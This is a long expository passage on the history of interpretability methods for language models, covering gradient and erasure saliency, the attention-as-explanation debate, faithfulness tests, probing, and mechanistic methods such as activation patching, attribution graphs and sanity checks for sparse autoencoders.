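Words are also discrete, which makes a gradient harder to interpret. Unlike a pixel's brightness, the word "hate" can't be changed slightly. Moving its embedding from (1, 2) to (1.05, 1.95) will almost certainly give a point that matches no word, so the gradient corresponds to a change that can't be made to the text. Replacing the word with another is a much larger step. If the new word's embedding is (2, 1), the embedding changes by (1, −1), and the gradient gives an estimated rise in the score of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but a linear estimate may be badly wrong over that distance.

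Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients raises the same difficulty. An embedding of zeros does not correspond to any word, so some researchers instead use the embedding of a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word.

Arras and colleagues showed why it matters whether a score can be negative. Their network sorted online discussion posts into 20 topics with 80% accuracy. They compared the sum of LRP's signed values with the squared length of the gradient, which is never negative. Then they deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero, much as others had deleted parts of photographs.

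In correctly classified posts, deleting the words with the highest values first lowered accuracy fastest with LRP, more slowly with the gradient, and slowest when words were deleted at random. The test on misclassified posts used values for the correct topic and deleted the words with the lowest values first. With LRP, this removed words that counted against the correct topic and accuracy rose, whereas with the gradient it removed words that hardly affected the score and accuracy improved less than with random deletion. The results matched those from images, though deleting words by zeroing their embeddings may confuse a text classifier, as grey patches confuse an image classifier.

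### A map that missed the decisive clause

Li and colleagues tested their gradient maps on three networks that process a sentence word by word and classify its sentiment. The simplest was a recurrent network that carries a single summary of the sentence forward from word to word. The other two were an LSTM, which adds a memory and learned controls over what enters and leaves it, and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions. For "I hate the movie", all three maps highlighted "hate", and the bidirectional LSTM's map did so most clearly.

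The simple network's map failed on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The network correctly labelled the sentence very negative, but the map highlighted only the second clause. When Li and colleagues gave the network "though the plot is interesting" alone, it labelled the clause positive with high confidence. The first clause must therefore have determined the negative label.

Anyone who trusted the map would conclude that the network ignored "hate". Li and colleagues suggested that first derivatives are too rough an approximation for a strongly nonlinear model. Saturation could produce this pattern, but they did not test for it.

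A year later, two of the same researchers criticised the gradient method for assuming that the score is a linear combination of the inputs. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) instead removed a word and measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. This method applies occlusion to text, and it also finds words that mislead a model. Removing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" raised the probability of the correct label. The word is usually an insult, but here it is part of a compliment.

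Erasure also works on parts of the model that readers don't see, such as single dimensions of word embeddings. When Li and colleagues erased these in one popular set of embeddings, they found that dimension 31 dominated almost every task. They removed it and retrained the network, and dimension 26 became dominant instead. Removing both did not reduce performance. The two dimensions mostly reflected how common a word is, and the network could get enough information from the remaining dimensions.

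Research on language models did not always follow vision. In 2016, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained a program to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes a model's answer. Fong and Vedaldi published their search for the smallest region of a photograph that decides a classifier's answer the following year.

### Are attention weights an explanation?

Language researchers already had another source of heatmaps in attention, a method first developed for machine translation. Attention takes a weighted average of the network's internal representations of the words, as it does with patches in a vision transformer. The weights are easy to display over a sentence, and many papers presented them as showing which words had led to the answer.

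Ghaeini and colleagues found a case where attention maps showed which words a network had matched, but not how the matches affected its decision. The network was given the sentence "A kid is playing in the garden" and had to classify a second sentence as contradicting it, following from it or doing neither. They compared three second sentences, each with a different correct answer. The attention maps looked much alike, but the gradients of the class score with respect to the attention values differed clearly. For the contradiction, the gradients highlighted the link between "is playing" and "taking a nap".

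Jain and Wallace (2019) ran a larger test in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights show which words matter, the weights should agree with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.37 means the methods agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Where the table gives a range, its ends are the averages for the two classes.

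| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leaving out words, LSTM | Attention and gradient, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The simpler network processes each word separately, so attention to a position is attention to that word alone. In a bidirectional LSTM, the representation at each position also contains information from the surrounding words. This probably explains much of the difference between the columns.

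The comparison uses gradients as the standard for judging attention weights, although the same field had criticised gradients three years earlier. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither gradients nor leaving out words is enough to interpret a network. They also held the attention weights fixed while computing the gradients, so the gradients miss any effect a word has by changing those weights. Low agreement therefore shows that the methods differ, but not which is wrong.

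Jain and Wallace also made an argument that did not depend on gradients. For a negative film review, the network's attention was mostly on "waste". They found different attention weights, mostly on "was", that gave the same output of 0.01. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for that output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, called the comparison with gradients "convincing" but disputed the argument from alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with parts trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each review, without showing that any trained network would produce the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

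Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In one, they forced all the attention weights to be equal, which barely affected accuracy on news articles, so attention could explain little there. In another, they retrained networks from different random starts to see how much the weights normally vary. In a third, they trained whole networks to give answers similar to the original network's, but with attention weights as different as possible. They found such networks, but the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

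In the remaining test, they gave the weights to a simple network that looks at each word without its neighbours. If the weights carry real information about which words matter, they should help it. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
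| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped. The alternative weights were much worse on two of these tasks but just as good on anaemia. The test shows that attention weights contain useful information about words, but not that they explain the LSTM's own decision.

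Bastings and Filippova thought the debate over attention had overlooked an obvious alternative, saliency methods, which are designed to show developers which words affected a prediction. These methods follow the whole computation from words to output, while attention describes one step, after the network may already have mixed information from different words. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that people judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients. They still considered the role of attention inside a network worth studying, and they did not endorse any particular saliency method. They wrote that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense.

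*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) still measures the importance of words by the length of the gradient, citing the 2009 and 2013 work on gradients. It notes that gradient methods are popular partly because they agree better with human judgements. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this agreement is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

Some researchers had called attention "inherently interpretable", but Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from the dispute that this claim should be tested like any other. They also pointed out that heatmaps rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. This assumption fails for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", because "though" changes how the two clauses combine. One family of tests from vision also transfers poorly to text. Ghorbani and colleagues could alter a photograph invisibly to see whether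 its map changed, but any change to a sentence replaces at least one word or character.

### Masking words and retraining

ROAR, the test that removes highlighted pixels and retrains the network, was easier to transfer to text. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) replaced highlighted words with a mask token, which keeps the text the same length.

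Redundant information was a problem for ROAR on images, and it is also a problem in text. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful map might highlight only "great". After the test masks that word, a retrained model can use "liked", so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a poor score. Madsen and colleagues therefore made a new map after each round of retraining. The new model's map should highlight "liked", which the test then masks too. On artificial data with four interchangeable inputs, this recursive version removed exactly the right ones, while the original ROAR did not.

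Madsen and colleagues tested four measures (attention, the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients) on eight datasets, with an LSTM and with RoBERTa, a transformer. No measure was consistently the most faithful, and the results depended on both the task and the model. They noted that this contradicted earlier findings from vision, where Hooker and colleagues had found that the standard gradient methods did worse than random on ImageNet. The result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to measure faithfulness for particular models and tasks.

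Integrated gradients needed about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, and the results rarely justified it. The recursive test's final score is also harder to interpret. After the first round, each map explains a retrained model, so the score describes a series of models instead of the one the user started with.

### What language researchers did on their own

Saphra and Wiegreffe dispute that NLP simply followed vision. They write that NLP researchers "occasionally borrowed" saliency methods but relied mainly on the geometry of representations, attention maps, probing and the study of single neurons.

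Some of these methods are older than the gradient maps of 2013. Li and colleagues trace plotting embeddings in two dimensions, to see which words cluster together, to work by Jeffrey Elman in 1989. They used such plots alongside their own gradient maps. In the plots, "not good" correctly appeared among the negative words, but so did "not bad".

Probing tests whether a model's internal values contain particular information. A researcher runs sentences through a trained model, records its internal values and trains a small classifier on them to predict, for example, whether each sentence's subject is singular or plural. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'* (2017), an early example, explains that looking at individual cells, as Karpathy and colleagues had done, allows few definite conclusions and becomes less useful as networks grow.

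The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, gives a rough picture of the field's interests. It received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. In their report on the workshop, the organisers, Alishahi and colleagues, named four dominant themes: changing the input and measuring how performance responds, probing, building models that are easier to explain, and testing models on simplified or formal languages. They did not include saliency among the four, but later described the visualisation of saliency and attention as "another well-represented approach".

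The paper that won the best paper award used probing to find where a language model tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. Nudging the model's internal values towards the correct answer then improved its predictions. Another paper probed networks with random weights and got surprisingly high accuracy for parts of speech, a warning that the small classifier used as the probe may do the learning itself. Adebayo and colleagues used random networks to test saliency maps in the same year. The two checks are similar, but nothing in the workshop report suggests that either group took the idea from the other.

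*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) seems to be evidence for the opposite view. It covers 50 papers from the main NLP conferences, of which 29 explained predictions by scoring the importance of features and 33 displayed their explanations as saliency heatmaps. But the survey includes only papers that justify predictions. It leaves out those that try to understand a model's behaviour in general, which excludes most probing. It also counts attention as a saliency approach, and 22 of the 29 feature-importance papers are in the group that includes attention.

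The sources mostly agree once one allows for these differences in scope. To explain single predictions, NLP researchers borrowed gradient maps, relevance propagation and several tests from vision, and acknowledged this in their papers. Many of their heatmaps, though, came from attention, which grew out of work on machine translation. The main methods for finding out what a model has learned about language came from outside vision. "Occasionally" may be too weak for the borrowing, since Saphra and Wiegreffe's five examples leave out Denil and colleagues and Aubakirova and Bansal. But the wider claim that vision set the agenda for research on language models is wrong for at least half of that agenda.

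### Input saliency for large language models

Large language models, like models that also take images, need a separate saliency map for each token they write. Li and colleagues faced this problem in 2015 with a network they trained to read a sentence and repeat it. Their map for the output word "hate" highlighted the area around "hate" in the input. But as the network wrote more, its output depended more on the words it had already written and less on the original sentence.

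The same happens on a larger scale when a model answers a long prompt. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, a full set of maps contains about 220,000 values, because each new token can depend on the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would need 10,000 gradient calculations. Testing the maps by retraining the model is even less practical. Madsen and colleagues already considered their test difficult to apply to T5, a large language model from 2019.

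Researchers have responded partly with methods that need less computation. AttnLRP needs only one backward pass for each token it explains, and Gong and colleagues' method needs none. In the 2026 projects that used these two methods to reduce unsupported statements and to reward a model in training, the map helps change what the model does without anyone having to look at it. Both projects involve models that take images as well as text, so saliency maps are partly being applied to images again, now through language models.

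People who work with text alone often use older methods. For example, the language specialists interviewed in 2025 favoured perturbation methods such as SHAP and LIME over gradients. One practical advantage of perturbation is that it needs only a model's outputs, and many companies offer their language models through an interface that does not provide gradients.

Attention maps also remain in use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network through its internal parts, still present attention patterns as saliency maps over the input, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. These researchers more often check the maps by changing the model's internal values and seeing whether its output changes.

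## Did the methods defined against saliency maps escape their problems?

The methods escaped these problems only partly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability began by reading a network's weights, which saliency maps don't explain. But they later returned to gradients to save computation, and the gradients failed in ways already known from saliency maps. Other researchers then tested sparse autoencoders, one of the field's main tools, on random networks as a control. The usual scores often didn't distinguish a trained network from a random one.

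### A name meant for sceptics

Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint two statements from 2024 in which Chris Olah explains why he introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability". Before starting an interpretability team at OpenAI, Olah worked at Google Brain, where many of his colleagues deeply distrusted saliency maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague who had been put off the whole subject by saliency maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted the new term to make such people realise that his work was quite different and reconsider it.

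The term therefore had a persuasive purpose as well as a technical one. These are recollections from several years later, though, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did not discuss saliency maps in *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the research programme. They wrote of the "mechanistic implementations of neurons", and contrasted their approach with most interpretability work, which they said looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour.

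### From which pixels matter to what the weights compute

Olah and colleagues looked for circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. A circuit is a small group of features and the weights that connect them. A feature is a neuron, or a combination of neurons, that responds to something recognisable.

One of their examples is a neuron that detects curves at a particular angle. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects it to a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer. The positive weights form a curve, so the neuron responds when the earlier detector finds short pieces of curve in the right places. Detectors for the opposite orientation connect to the neuron through negative weights and suppress it. To test this account, the researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

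In another circuit, the network recognises left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two separate pathways. Each pathway suppresses the other, and a later layer combines them. A saliency map might highlight the dog's head but could not reveal this arrangement.

For example, the two-pixel score x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the larger of the two pixel values. The formula gives this rule for every image, while a gradient map only highlights whichever pixel is brighter in one particular image.

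Olah and colleagues argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. But each claim covers only a tiny part of the network. Some neurons also respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five different things, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

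### Gradients return inside the network

After several members of the team moved to Anthropic, they turned to language models in 2021. To find the relevant parts of such a model, researchers often use activation patching, which compares two prompts that differ in one detail. For example:

- Clean prompt: John and Mary go to a store, and John hands over a bag. The sentence breaks off just before the name of the person who receives it, so the right continuation is "Mary".
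- Corrupted prompt: the same sentence, except that Mary hands over the bag. The right continuation is "John".

The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt but replaces one internal value (an activation) with its value from the clean prompt. If the model now prefers "Mary", that activation carried the decisive information. Each replacement requires a separate run, so testing every activation in a model with millions of them takes a lot of compute.

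Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), proposed estimating all the effects at once. If M is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", and a is an activation, then

estimated change in M = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · gradient of M with respect to a

where the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that change from (1, 0) to (3, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The estimate is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8.

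This is Simonyan and colleagues' linear approximation from 2013, with an activation in place of the photograph:

S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w·(I − I₀)

M(a_clean) ≈ M(a_corrupted) + g·(a_clean − a_corrupted)

Both lines use a gradient (w or g) at one point to predict the result of moving to another. Nanda did the work at Anthropic in early 2022 and credits Olah with suggesting gradient-based approximations. Olah had named the field to set it apart from saliency maps, but his suggestion helped bring their mathematics back into it.

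Two runs of the model and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every activation. For GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda calculated that this takes about 30,000 times less computation than patching each attention head at each position. On a smaller version of GPT-2, the estimates agreed well with real patching for the outputs of attention heads. They were poor for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, because the method uses a linear approximation that is reliable only for small changes, and replacing the whole total is a large change.

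Nanda recommended the method for generating hypotheses that researchers then test by real patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that a simple version of the method found circuits better than existing automated methods.

### The second prompt is a baseline

Activation patching avoids one weakness of occlusion because its replacement is a value the network produced on another input, not an arbitrary grey square. But the corrupted prompt serves as a baseline, so the result depends on which prompt the researcher chooses. Both prompts above call for a name at the end, so comparing them can show how the model selects between John and Mary, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

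The direction of the replacement matters too. Suppose two activations are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Nanda describes what happens when either of them is enough for the answer, and when the answer needs both:

| | One clean value copied into the corrupted run | One corrupted value copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: max(a, b) | Score rises from 0 to 1 | Score stays at 1 |
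| Both are needed: min(a, b) | Score stays at 0 | Score falls from 1 to 0 |

In the first case, an activation can look decisive or irrelevant, depending on the direction. Occlusion had the same difficulty with a photograph of two dogs. The problem is harder in some models because when one attention head stops working, another changes its behaviour and takes over.

A finding may also hold only for the kind of prompt used. Nanda cites a small model in which one attention head did two jobs within the same circuit. A study with narrower prompts could have found one job and missed the other.

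### Two ways the estimate misses

A 1,024-token prompt to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, involves 2.7 billion neuron activations. Nobody can patch them all, so researchers need the fast estimate to catch the important ones. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two common reasons why it misses some.

The first problem is saturation, which also affected gradient maps of photographs. Attention weights come from a softmax. If only one score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the score on this curve is 8, which gives a weight of 0.9997, and patching would lower the score to 0. The weight would fall to 0.5, a drop of about 0.5, but an estimate based on the slope at 8 gives a drop of only 0.003. The estimate would be close to zero even though the activation has a large effect.

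They address this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. DeepLIFT had dealt with saturation similarly, by using actual changes instead of gradients.

The second reason is that an activation's direct effect on the output can be mostly cancelled by its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. When they block the layer responsible for the indirect effect, the result is the direct effect of 1.

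The improved method, AtP\*, found important activations more efficiently than the original, which had already beaten the other fast methods tested. The researchers still confirm the highest-ranked activations by actually patching them. They also patch random groups of the rest to estimate how likely it is that AtP\* missed an activation with a large effect.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a language model gets from one prompt to one answer. The method replaces part of each layer with a trained substitute whose units are easier to describe. It also fixes the attention weights and the factors that rescale activations between layers at their values for that prompt. Nanda had suggested fixing the attention weights because doing so makes each attention head linear.

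With these parts fixed, one unit's effect on the input of another is also linear. The strength of a link is therefore the first unit's activation multiplied by a gradient. This is the same calculation as gradient times input, but without the error from saturation, because the gradient stays constant as the activation changes.

The links describe the substitute model, which may not work in quite the same way as the original, so part of the error has moved there. Fixing the attention weights also leaves out why the model attended to those words. The researchers therefore check important links by changing the corresponding activations in the original model and seeing whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

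### Random networks return as a control

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve the problem of neurons with several meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and most of the numbers z are zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, called a latent, stands for a single concept.

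There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers automate the work. A language model reads the passages that activate a latent most and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active. If the predictions are good, the latent gets a high interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind the randomisation tests of 2018 to these scores. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model:

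- the trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same average and spread
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before any training
- a control with trained weights, in which every word or piece of a word got a new random embedding each time it occurred.

They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored about as well as guessing. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for smaller models, which agrees with a 2023 study in which similar scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

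A likely reason is that a random network's activations still identify the input word. A latent that is active only on the word "river" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about rivers. The control removes this information by making "river" look different each time. Similarly, an untrained image classifier can produce a saliency map that shows the edges in the photograph.

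Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each latent. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The autoencoders had therefore found something in the trained model that was absent from the random ones, but the interpretability score did not capture this difference. The researchers conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that a latent reflects learned computation. The paper's earlier title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", emphasized the autoencoders instead of the scores.

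### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They first tried ordinary autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When the features varied in frequency, as they do in real data, four popular designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, which shows that an autoencoder can reproduce the data well while missing most of the true features.

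The true features of real language models are unknown, so the researchers compared trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds. The first had fixed random directions. The second had fixed random weights in its encoder, the part that determines when each latent is active. In the third, the directions could change, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

One of their tests involved intervening on the model. They replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. These are the results for reconstruction and for editing, from two different designs of autoencoder:

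| | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, and they cite interpretability scores of 0.87 and 0.90 as further evidence. But the close matches in the table come from the third kind of baseline, which is not really random. Its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The two kinds with fixed random parts did clearly worse on both tests. The evidence is stronger on a test of whether single latents correspond to concepts such as a person's profession, where an autoencoder with random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one.

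The editing result is still a problem for anyone who treats a successful intervention as proof. A training procedure chose which latents to replace, and with tens of thousands of directions to choose from, it could find a useful set even when the directions were random. The edit shows that changing those latents changes the answer as intended, but not that each latent is a concept the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

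### The dispute over repeated mistakes

Critics say mechanistic interpretability researchers rediscovered methods and problems that language researchers already knew. Saphra and Wiegreffe collect such complaints from 2023 and 2024. One researcher joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Another said that a well-known paper had ignored about five years of relevant work.

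Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Nanda cited one of the 2020 papers in the article on attribution patching. Language researchers had learned that they needed random controls when, in 2018 and 2019, badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

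This was partly because the two groups published in different places. Until mid-2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched an academic database for publications from 2024 and found 960 for "interpretable machine learning" but 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning". They warn that such searches miss blog posts and papers that don't use the term. These omissions support the complaint about separation, but they also make the count of 23 a poor measure of how much research there was.

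Researchers only partly forgot the lesson of the randomisation tests. The 2023 study that made sparse autoencoders popular included a random-network control, and its scores passed. Others found the weakness when they repeated the check on larger models. Heap and colleagues cite the 2018 tests as their precedent.

Defenders reply that these methods are used to answer a different question from saliency maps. Their best example is the induction head, which helps a language model continue a repeated pattern. After "A B A B A", one attention head marks each word with the word before it. A second head uses these marks to find a word that followed an earlier "A" and copies it, so the model predicts "B". A heatmap could highlight the earlier "B" but would not explain how the two heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe, otherwise critical, agree that this work went beyond earlier studies of single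 attention heads. They also think the study of circuits was new and important within computer vision.

The other defence, that researchers can check their answers by intervening on the network, separates the two fields less clearly. Lapuschkin and colleagues intervened when they pasted the horse tag onto a photograph of a car, and many early studies of neurons in language models used interventions too. Patching also lets researchers test a claim about a particular step inside the network. A saliency map doesn't describe such steps, so removing pixels can only test which parts of the input mattered.

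According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the clash eventually led to a productive exchange, and the groups have become less distinct. Probing, for instance, is much older than the term "mechanistic interpretability", but many people now count it as a mechanistic method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey Saphra co-wrote, treats the recent work as part of a longer history. It traces sparse autoencoders to 1990s research on sparse coding and describes the debates about attention as echoing the earlier ones about saliency maps.

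Barez and colleagues also note that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts can find different features in the same model, a problem that users of saliency maps would recognise. They propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims and cite recent calls for such claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the most serious failures of AI systems, including those that behavioural tests handle poorly.
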